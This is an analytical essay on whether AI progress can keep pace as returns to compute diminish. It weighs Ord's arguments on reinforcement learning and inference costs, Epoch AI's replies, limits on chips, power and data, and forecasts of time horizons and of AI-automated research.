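The persistence claim therefore holds only if spending keeps growing. Better chips help, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar improves by only about 1.3 times a year. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose by about 70% a year between 2024 and 2026. Four more years at that rate would take it to about $6 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of current US GDP.

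In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord argues that computer scientists would normally take such a relationship as a sign that a method was failing. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the error, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and spending 70 times as much on almost anything should bring a noticeable improvement. Progress was fast each year despite the poor return per dollar, and he thinks the scaling laws excited developers because early budgets were tiny compared with what a large company could afford.

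Ord adds that better algorithms don't change the exponent, but cut the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, about three a year. This is true, but each year's saving gives a developer the same benefit as tripling the size of a training run.

Time horizons have improved much more than prediction error as compute has grown. If the horizon doubled every seven months while training compute grew fivefold a year, each tenfold increase in compute came with horizons five or six times as long. Better algorithms and longer reasoning account for some of that, so the comparison overstates the effect of compute. But if a model's chance of failing at each step of a task had fallen only as fast as its prediction error, horizons would have grown by only about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute. Average error in predicting text is apparently a poor guide to how often a model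 fails at a long task.

### A test with a maximum score

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve relating models' training compute to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions from many academic subjects. The curve levels off near 95%, and Shukla treats 90% as a rough stand-in for AGI. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations, where scores are rising by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. That rate falls to about 3 points at about 10^26 operations, and to less than one point at more than 10^27.

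Shukla anchored the curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points can't show where scores level off. He tried several other formulas and found that they agreed at high compute, but the ones he names all level off by design.

Shukla also took his exponent, 0.34, from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who estimated it for model size. Their figures imply an exponent of about 0.15 for compute when model size and data grow together. With that exponent, Shukla's curve would climb more slowly and take longer to flatten.

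The main problem, which better data wouldn't solve, is that scores can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly triple every time its developer multiplies compute by ten. A model that starts at even odds, or 50%, scores 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8% after successive tenfold increases. The gains shrink from 25 points to 15, 6.4 and 2.4, although the odds tripled each time. If some of the official answers are wrong, scores flatten even earlier.

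A score may therefore flatten because the model is nearing the limit of its ability or because the test is running out of hard questions. To tell which, researchers need a harder test or a measure without a maximum, such as the time horizon. Shukla doesn't expect progress to end. He thinks limits on scaling will push developers towards longer reasoning, more efficient architectures and better use of existing models.

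### Altman's claim about value

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agrees that capability grows slowly with spending. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, he claims that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he also claims that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

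The second claim has to be stronger than it might seem. Let K be the base-10 logarithm of compute, C, so that K rises by one with each tenfold increase, and suppose that each such step multiplies a model's value by m. Then

value = m^K = C^(log₁₀ m)

If m is 3, value grows exponentially with capability, but ten times the compute brings in only three times the value. Returns in dollars diminish when m is below 10 and increase when it is above 10. If growth is super-exponential, m keeps rising, so it would eventually pass 10 and investors would be right to keep multiplying their spending.

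Altman gives no evidence that value behaves this way. OpenAI later published side-by-side charts showing that its compute and revenue had each tripled every year. If compute caused the revenue, m would be almost exactly 10. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord finds this too neat to believe, since the relationship would have had to hold through a change from scaling pretraining to scaling RL and inference. He thinks it more likely that rising revenue paid for the compute, and doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

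One could also estimate a model's value from wages. A task that takes an engineer twice as long costs an employer about twice as much, so the value might rise in proportion to the model's time horizon. On the rough figures above, m would then be 5 or 6, which still means diminishing returns. Ben West, who raised this calculation in the discussion with Ord, called it an implausible simplification, and he is probably right. A model that can finish a month's project alone may be worth much more than one that can do twenty separate days of work, because nobody has to divide up the project and check every piece.

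The best evidence for Altman's view may have come after he wrote. Between January and August 2026, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled, while the biggest cloud companies' capital spending rose by 84% in a full year. But some of that revenue came from existing models reaching new customers, and growth slowed in the autumn. The value of AI may also be limited. If AI earns money mainly by replacing workers, its income can't exceed what employers now pay them unless it also makes the economy much larger.

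### Reinforcement learning from a low starting point

Most of the argument so far concerns pretraining. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate what developers get from the newer ways of using compute.

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. One showed accuracy rising as OpenAI used more compute for RL, and the other as the model used more inference compute on each problem. Both charts covered about a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute.

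The RL line was about half as steep as the inference line, so 100 times as much RL compute gives about the same gain as 10 times as much inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Ord checked this against later models. In OpenAI's chart for o3, o1's successor, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 showed a similar reduction in tokens over o3, but this is weaker support because Ord had to assume that GPT-5 received another tenfold increase in RL.

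Longer reasoning may explain the factor of two. As RL teaches a model to reason for longer, each practice attempt uses more compute. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If each tenfold increase in steps brings the same gain, the RL line will be half as steep as it would have been with attempts of constant length.

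Scaling up RL still looked cheap because developers started with so little of it. Suppose RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. Ten times as much RL adds 10%, which raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company was spending as much on RL as on pretraining by July 2025. Ord estimated in November 2025 that the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would make training about a million times as expensive.

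He also estimated that matching the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take roughly a millionfold increase in RL. This is the least reliable of his numbers, because it combines the reading of the o1 charts with separate estimates of how training compares with inference, and any error grows when he extends it over so many orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the factor of 10,000. Ord reads slopes from a few points, and small details that OpenAI hasn't published could change those slopes. One complaint was that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord's preprint already included a labelled version that confirmed the hundredfold range. The evidence still comes almost entirely from one company and one kind of mathematics problem.

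Epoch AI's better objection is that RL methods improve. In a separate study of RL at much smaller scales, one method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope would eliminate the difference Ord found between RL and inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when RL was a tiny part of the cost, and may have become much more efficient since.

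### Costs that customers pay every time

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost across all its customers. Suppose it spends an extra $1 billion on training and sells 100 billion answers. The extra training adds one cent to the cost of each answer, or a tenth of a cent if the developer sells ten times as many. If the developer instead gets the same improvement by letting the model reason 30 times as long, an answer that used to cost two cents to produce will cost 60 cents, however many answers the developer sells.

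Ord worries most that reasoning models have moved costs in this direction. In one comparison of Anthropic models, reinforcement learning had taught the reasoning model to make good use of chains of reasoning roughly 30 times as long, and the longer reasoning improved its scores much more than the training alone did.

If the cost of running AI agents rises faster than the length of the tasks they can do, the agents could become too expensive to use for those tasks. Ord estimated their hourly cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He divided the cost of running a model on a task by the time the task takes a human engineer. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. A human engineer costs about $120 an hour on the same chart.

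The hourly price of using a model rose steeply near the limit of what it could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate, and failed half of them. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence, since the chart covered few models and METR seemed to have estimated some of OpenAI's prices.

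Greenblatt (2026) replied for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He pointed out that the cost per task can rise because the model is doing a bigger task, which would also cost more to give to a human, or because it is using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. A model that does two days of work for twice the price of one day's work hasn't become less economical. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper.

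Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models doing bigger tasks at about the same fraction of human cost. He illustrated this with invented data, so his charts are not evidence for it. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so he and Greenblatt mostly disagree about the facts.

METR's curves can't settle the question because METR gave its agents generous budgets and recorded how far they had got at each lower cost. An agent told at the start that it had only $5 to spend would probably plan differently and get more done. Both men agree that the curves don't show the best performance available at each price. A better test would use agents that try to spend as little as possible, and compare how quickly their time horizons double with how quickly the cost of reaching those horizons doubles.

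### The falling price of fixed performance

Epoch AI's other reply to Ord is that high costs don't last. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer 27% of the questions on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

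Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found the same range in current and past prices for running benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They then looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left an improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. On graduate-level science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the figure at 3.22, with a wide 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

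Algorithms and hardware together account for about a fourfold fall in prices each year. Where prices fell tenfold, much of the rest presumably came from sellers accepting lower margins, and they can't keep cutting margins forever. Epoch AI gives other reasons the fall might slow. Very small models may never manage long tasks well however developers train them, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

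Altman says AI prices fall tenfold every year. As an example, he says the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices at launch fell only four- to sixfold between those two models. The larger figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Prices per token also don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

Gundlach and colleagues found that while a given level of performance got cheaper, the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. If the best model costs $1 a task today, next year's best might cost $3 to $18, and today's performance might cost 10 to 20 cents. Customers who always want the best would pay 15 to 180 times as much next year as those satisfied with today's performance.

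Gaps of this size already exist between models on sale at the same time. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with data, an average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and about $0.055 with GLM, a Chinese model, at October 2026 list prices. The price difference doesn't show how much better Astra's work was, but a buyer would need a good reason to pay about 150 times as much. So Ord and Epoch AI can both be right. Each capability soon becomes affordable, while the newest ones can still get more expensive every year.

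### Ord's forecast and the results of 2026

In February 2026 Ord expected only a little slowing that year and more from 2027. He thought developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He didn't expect companies to stop scaling altogether. He guessed that the contribution of extra compute to AI progress would fall by about half, but allowed that someone might find another way to use compute well.

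The slight slowdown he expected didn't show up in the best-known measures in 2026. Time horizons and Anthropic's models both improved faster than before, although Naam's data on OpenAI's real research tasks show much slower growth.

These results provide little evidence about 2027, because Ord's argument is about cost, which the headline measures mostly leave out. He also warned that scores on benchmarks made of tasks a computer can check could keep rising after progress elsewhere had slowed.

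If METR is right that Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from using AI to build AI, Ord could be right about compute but wrong about the overall pace of progress, because better research could make up for the weaker effect of scaling. His forecast would look right if, by the end of 2027, time horizons had stopped growing quickly among agents that cost, say, no more than a tenth of a human's wage.

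### More researchers for the same progress

Ord expects researchers to become more important as extra compute becomes less useful. But research effort can have diminishing returns too, and chip research is the best-known example.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the diminishing returns to chip research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (*American Economic Review*, 2020). Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows steadily by about 35% a year. To estimate how many researchers this took, they divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Maintaining the same pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by almost 7% a year over that period.

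They also found that research productivity was falling in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was growing no faster.

Here too, whether research productivity fell depends on the unit. The average chip researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, because each doubling started from a much larger number. Productivity fell only in terms of percentage growth, but that is still the right measure for judging whether Moore's law can continue, since the law is about doublings.

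Jones had earlier described the general pattern with an equation for the production of ideas. In words, the growth rate of technology depends on how many people work on it and on how far it has already come. In symbols,

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, such as transistors per chip or algorithmic efficiency.
- S is research effort, and α is a constant.
- λ is at most 1. It is lower when researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.
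- β measures how much harder progress gets. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If it is positive, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder.

For the growth rate to stay constant, S^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. If g_S is the growth rate of research effort and g_A the growth rate of technology, this means that λ × g_S = β × g_A, or

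g_A = λ × g_S / β

Steady progress therefore requires steadily growing effort. With λ set to 1, β for chips is about 0.07/0.35, or 0.2, so each doubling of transistors required about 15% more researchers. Someone who saw only the steady doublings could easily have missed the growth in effort.

The equation also shows what happens if effort stops growing. Technology keeps improving, but the growth rate starts to fall, and after t years it is

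g_A / (1 + λ × g_S × t)

where g_A and g_S are the rates before effort levelled off. For chips, the growth rate would halve after about 15 years and would still be about 60% of its old level after ten. Suppose instead that steady progress in AI has required research effort to double every year. If effort then stayed level, the growth rate would halve in about 17 months and fall to about an eighth within ten years. The faster effort had to grow to keep progress steady, the sooner progress slows when it stops growing.

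Nobody knows β for AI with any confidence. Research effort in AI includes computing for experiments as well as people, and AI systems that do research would add to it. But the equation weakens an argument that Alexander relies on, that a rapidly growing number of AI researchers will quickly find whatever has to replace LLMs. Their number may have had to grow that fast just to keep progress at its old rate.

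## Limits on computing supply, and how far progress would slow

Developers need computing power to train models and to test research ideas, and they can't buy more of it than chip factories, power companies and builders can supply. So far supply has grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or doubles every seven months.

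Demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the newest Nvidia chips could produce with one large open-weight model grows about 3.4-fold a year. Token use by people and companies was growing about tenfold a year. The comparison is rough, because many of the tokens used come from small models that need much less computing.

Prices in late 2026 suggest that the shortage is real. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave was "largely sold out through 2027" and that prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips had risen by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its GPUs in use and renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. The persistence claim depends on prices like these leading to more supply. They do, but the supply of some inputs can grow within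 months, while others take years.

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that those inputs would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed. That would keep training compute close to its trend for the rest of the decade. They thought electricity and chips were the inputs most likely to limit growth.

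### Chips and memory

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it buys the machines that print their finest features from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. It says a new factory takes two to three years to build, so a factory it starts in response to the 2026 shortage won't produce chips until 2028 or later.

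Some parts of the process expand faster. TSMC roughly doubled its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, in both 2024 and 2025. Owners can also keep old chips running for longer. Thoelcke quotes the television presenter Jim Cramer as saying that CoreWeave's chief executive expects to earn more next year from chips he bought four years ago than he has in any year since buying them. High prices therefore add some supply immediately, though an old chip does less work than a new one for the same electricity.

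High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the processors must read the model's weights from this memory. In Epoch AI's example, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia chips reads them in a little under a thousandth of a second. One reading can serve many customers, but the rack must also read a separate record of each customer's text so far, which grows with the text. Epoch AI expects memory to be the main limit in the short run, especially for AI agents, which work through long files.

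Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of this memory. Each gigabyte takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The companies can raise output within months by making less memory for phones and laptops. This is partly why contract prices for ordinary memory, as estimated by the research firm TrendForce, nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. New factories take much longer. Micron announced one in Idaho in 2022, and in late 2025 it expected the first output in mid-2027. Even so, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing about 4.1-fold a year, faster than their processing power.

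### Electricity, grids and building

Sevilla and colleagues calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 6 gigawatts of power. The largest single sites that companies were discussing in 2024 would have had 1 to 5 gigawatts, so developers might have to spread a run over several sites. Companies' plans have grown since then. udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Oracle alone expects to add 7 gigawatts over the next few years and to have over 10 gigawatts by the end of its 2028 financial year. That capacity will serve many customers at many sites, but a total of 6 gigawatts no longer looks extraordinary.

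The price of electricity seldom limits computing supply. One gigawatt used all year at $60 a megawatt-hour costs about $525 million. Building and equipping a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $40 billion, or $8 billion a year over five years. If the price of electricity tripled, the total yearly cost would rise by only about 12%. AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other buyer for power, provided that suppliers can deliver it.

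New power plants are slow to come online, though. The typical American plant that opened in 2023 had asked for a grid connection about five years earlier. Some developers avoid the wait by putting gas turbines next to the data centre, as xAI did in Memphis in 2024. But so many developers want turbines that GE Vernova, a leading maker, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly four years of output at the rate it planned to reach in 2026.

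By then, prospective customers in Texas had asked the grid operator to connect more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the state's record demand. Many of these requests are speculative, since a developer may apply in several places and build in one. Texas paused grid approvals in late 2026, and a company can't shorten such a pause by offering more for electricity.

Builders cause delays too. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because its suppliers delivered late, according to udn. When capacity more than triples every year, a company with 10% less capacity than it planned is only about a month behind. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, blames such delays on power, permits and a shortage of skilled workers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion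 worth in three years, according to a count by The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Four companies alone expected to spend more than eight times that $85 billion in 2026.

Longer building times could slow progress more than cancellations. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that the time from decision to working computers grows with the size of the project. A small order can come from stock, a very large one needs a new data centre, and an even larger one needs new power plants and chip factories. They estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds very roughly a year.

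Suppose a developer increases its compute tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year, and waits to see how well each generation of models sells before ordering compute for the next. If the next tenfold increase takes three years instead, growth falls to about 2.2-fold a year. Developers can avoid this slowdown by ordering before they know how sales turn out, as many have. But the longer they have to wait, the more they stand to lose if sales disappoint.

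### Training data

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, or 20 times as much. When developers enlarge a model and its training data in proportion, the data grows only with the square root of compute, so 20 times the text supports about 400 times the compute. Multiplying the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model by 400 gives about 1.5 × 10^28 operations, less than a tenth of what Sevilla and colleagues thought possible by 2030. They expected developers to make up the difference by reusing text and by training on images, audio and video.

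Developers can also spend money to get new data within months. They pay experts to write problems and programmers to build practice environments for RL, and they use existing models to generate examples. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of data will respond to spending more readily than ordinary web text, where filtering out low-quality material gives a large improvement only once. But developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. It is also much easier to produce another thousand programming problems with checkable answers than a thousand good examples of scientific judgement.

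METR looked for such limits during its review of Anthropic and, in a passage thezvi quotes, concluded that there was no evidence of significant limits from data, compute or algorithms over the next 12 months. METR added that it wasn't confident in this view, which had changed several times as it learned more. A chip factory also takes more than a year to build, so the finding is only weak evidence about limits in 2029.

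### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how METR's time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly. They argue that algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. This challenges the common assumption that better algorithms would keep progress going.

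They start from the idea that a model's time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute. This is training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, so doubling either has the same effect. If 1% more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ%, then growth rates add up:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

For algorithms they use the same ideas equation that Jones used for technology in general, with one change. Research effort consists only of the compute that researchers use for experiments, E. Progress in algorithms then settles at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute:

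growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, then C and E grow at the same rate, g. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which could hardly have happened if γ had been changing.

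The assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments makes a large difference. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about a quarter. In their theory, it would slow by half. The assumption is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. Human researchers also matter, but when Whitfill and colleagues added them to the equation, using figures for OpenAI, the slowdown was still about 45%.

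### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but not in algorithms, so they used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained in almost the same way. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

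If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each model family, all with the same slope. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text for their size. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

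The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Historically, each tenfold increase in compute has come with a horizon five or six times as long, but that growth also reflects better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence limited because it comes from two model families. It also covers only the link between compute and time horizon. The theory's more controversial claim is that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and comparing models with the same algorithms can't test that.

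They then applied the theory to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On the old trend, AI would have had a 50% chance of completing a one-month task in 2029. The slowdown delays this to 2033, and it delays an 80% chance by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require has to happen after growth has slowed. If the flattening at the top of the graph is real, the delays are longer, and even one-week tasks at 50% success arrive seven years late instead of two.

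### What a halving would mean

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that in spring 2026 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, but warned that readings at that level are noisy. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings.

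| | Growth continues | Growth rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 24 months | 47 months |
| Doubling every four months | 14 months | 27 months |

Counting from spring 2026, AI would reach one-month tasks in spring 2028 at the older rate of progress, or in early 2030 if compute growth halved immediately. At the faster rate that forecasters reported in 2026, it would reach them in mid-2027, or in mid-2028 with the halving. So uncertainty about the current rate of progress matters about as much as a halving of compute growth.

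Neither case is a stall, because the time horizon would still be growing quickly. Progress would stall only if spending nearly stopped growing. In OpenAI's record, time horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate. If that continued but spending levelled off, and only better chips increased compute, by about 1.3-fold a year, the horizon would double about every 32 months instead of every seven. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, although it is only one company and its capacity would continue to grow.

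### Has the steady trend broken?

The theory depends on steady growth, but growth doesn't look steady in METR's recent data. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about METR's January 2026 update, put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about three and a half months, half the original estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

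Some of the apparent acceleration could be noise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for the best model two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. At the low end of that range, Opus 4.6 would be no improvement over the earlier model.

If the acceleration is real, its implications for the theory depend on its cause. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Mythos's jump may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating. That would fit the theory well. RL is harder to fit in, because the cheap early increases that Ord described raised γ for a few years. Like Ord, the LessWrong post predicts a slower pace once RL takes up a sizeable part of compute spending, in 2026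 or 2027. If so, a forecast based on only the old rate or only the new one is likely to be wrong.

The spending projections are out of date too. The press report that Whitfill and colleagues used put OpenAI's computing bill at about $350 billion, less than half of what the company has since committed to spend, though the two totals may not cover the same things. In the theory, progress depends on how fast compute is growing, so a larger total doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in 2030. A company that buys compute earlier progresses faster now and more slowly later. The slowdown could also come before 2028 if OpenAI couldn't finance its commitments.

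### AI as a substitute for researchers

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that AI systems could do AI research well enough for progress to accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, ask what this would take. They describe a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort and so leads to still better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human staff or compute.

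Whether the loop sustains itself depends on three numbers multiplied together:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points. Research effort has to triple to produce the next tripling of efficiency, so the 7-point gain must itself triple research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

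To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model didn't clearly show that AI made programmers any faster. In April 2026 Anthropic staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% a point. At that rate, a seven-point improvement would less than double research effort, and the acceleration would fade unless the company added people or compute.

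The 9% is an average, and the latest improvements probably help more than the early ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they acknowledge that they have almost no direct evidence about how much each point adds to research.

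Other evidence suggests the loop is weak in places. METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Human contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, at a cost METR very roughly estimated at $2,500 per 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 each, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were cheaper than people for at most the first few thousand dollars of spending, then ran out of useful ideas. But they started from a version that people had already optimised 77 times, and newer models might do better.

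AI that is very good at just some parts of research may produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on that step can save at most another 0.5 units.

Another reason automated researchers may be unable to replace compute is that many of the best recent algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If such improvements inherently depend on scale, even a very capable automated researcher with a fixed supply of chips would soon need more of them to use its discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may instead reflect what researchers were looking for while compute was growing. If chips became scarce, both people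 and AI might turn to methods that suit small runs.

### What the companies' own figures add

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's review of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company's rate of progress had recently about doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. Whitfill and colleagues' theory doesn't account for such a speedup, so it may no longer apply to Anthropic.

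The estimate varies widely with the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), alternative analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth of spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. That may still be consistent with METR's finding, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

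Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Algorithms are only one of the two sources of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she guesses that the increase in labour is now around tenfold, but calls this very uncertain.

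Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from quick polls on Slack. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

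Experiments haven't produced a better estimate. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trial of AI coding tools had run into trouble because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thought the tools were probably helping more than they had a year earlier, but said its data were very weak evidence of how much.

Even taken at face value, the most enthusiastic reports from inside Anthropic, of a 12-fold gain in researchers' productivity, don't show that the loop can keep itself going. A self-sustaining acceleration would require total research effort to grow by 15% a point, which compounds to roughly 10- to 12-fold over 16 points. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, making researchers 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 3.5. The internal models presumably also score more than 16 points above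 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raises the threshold.

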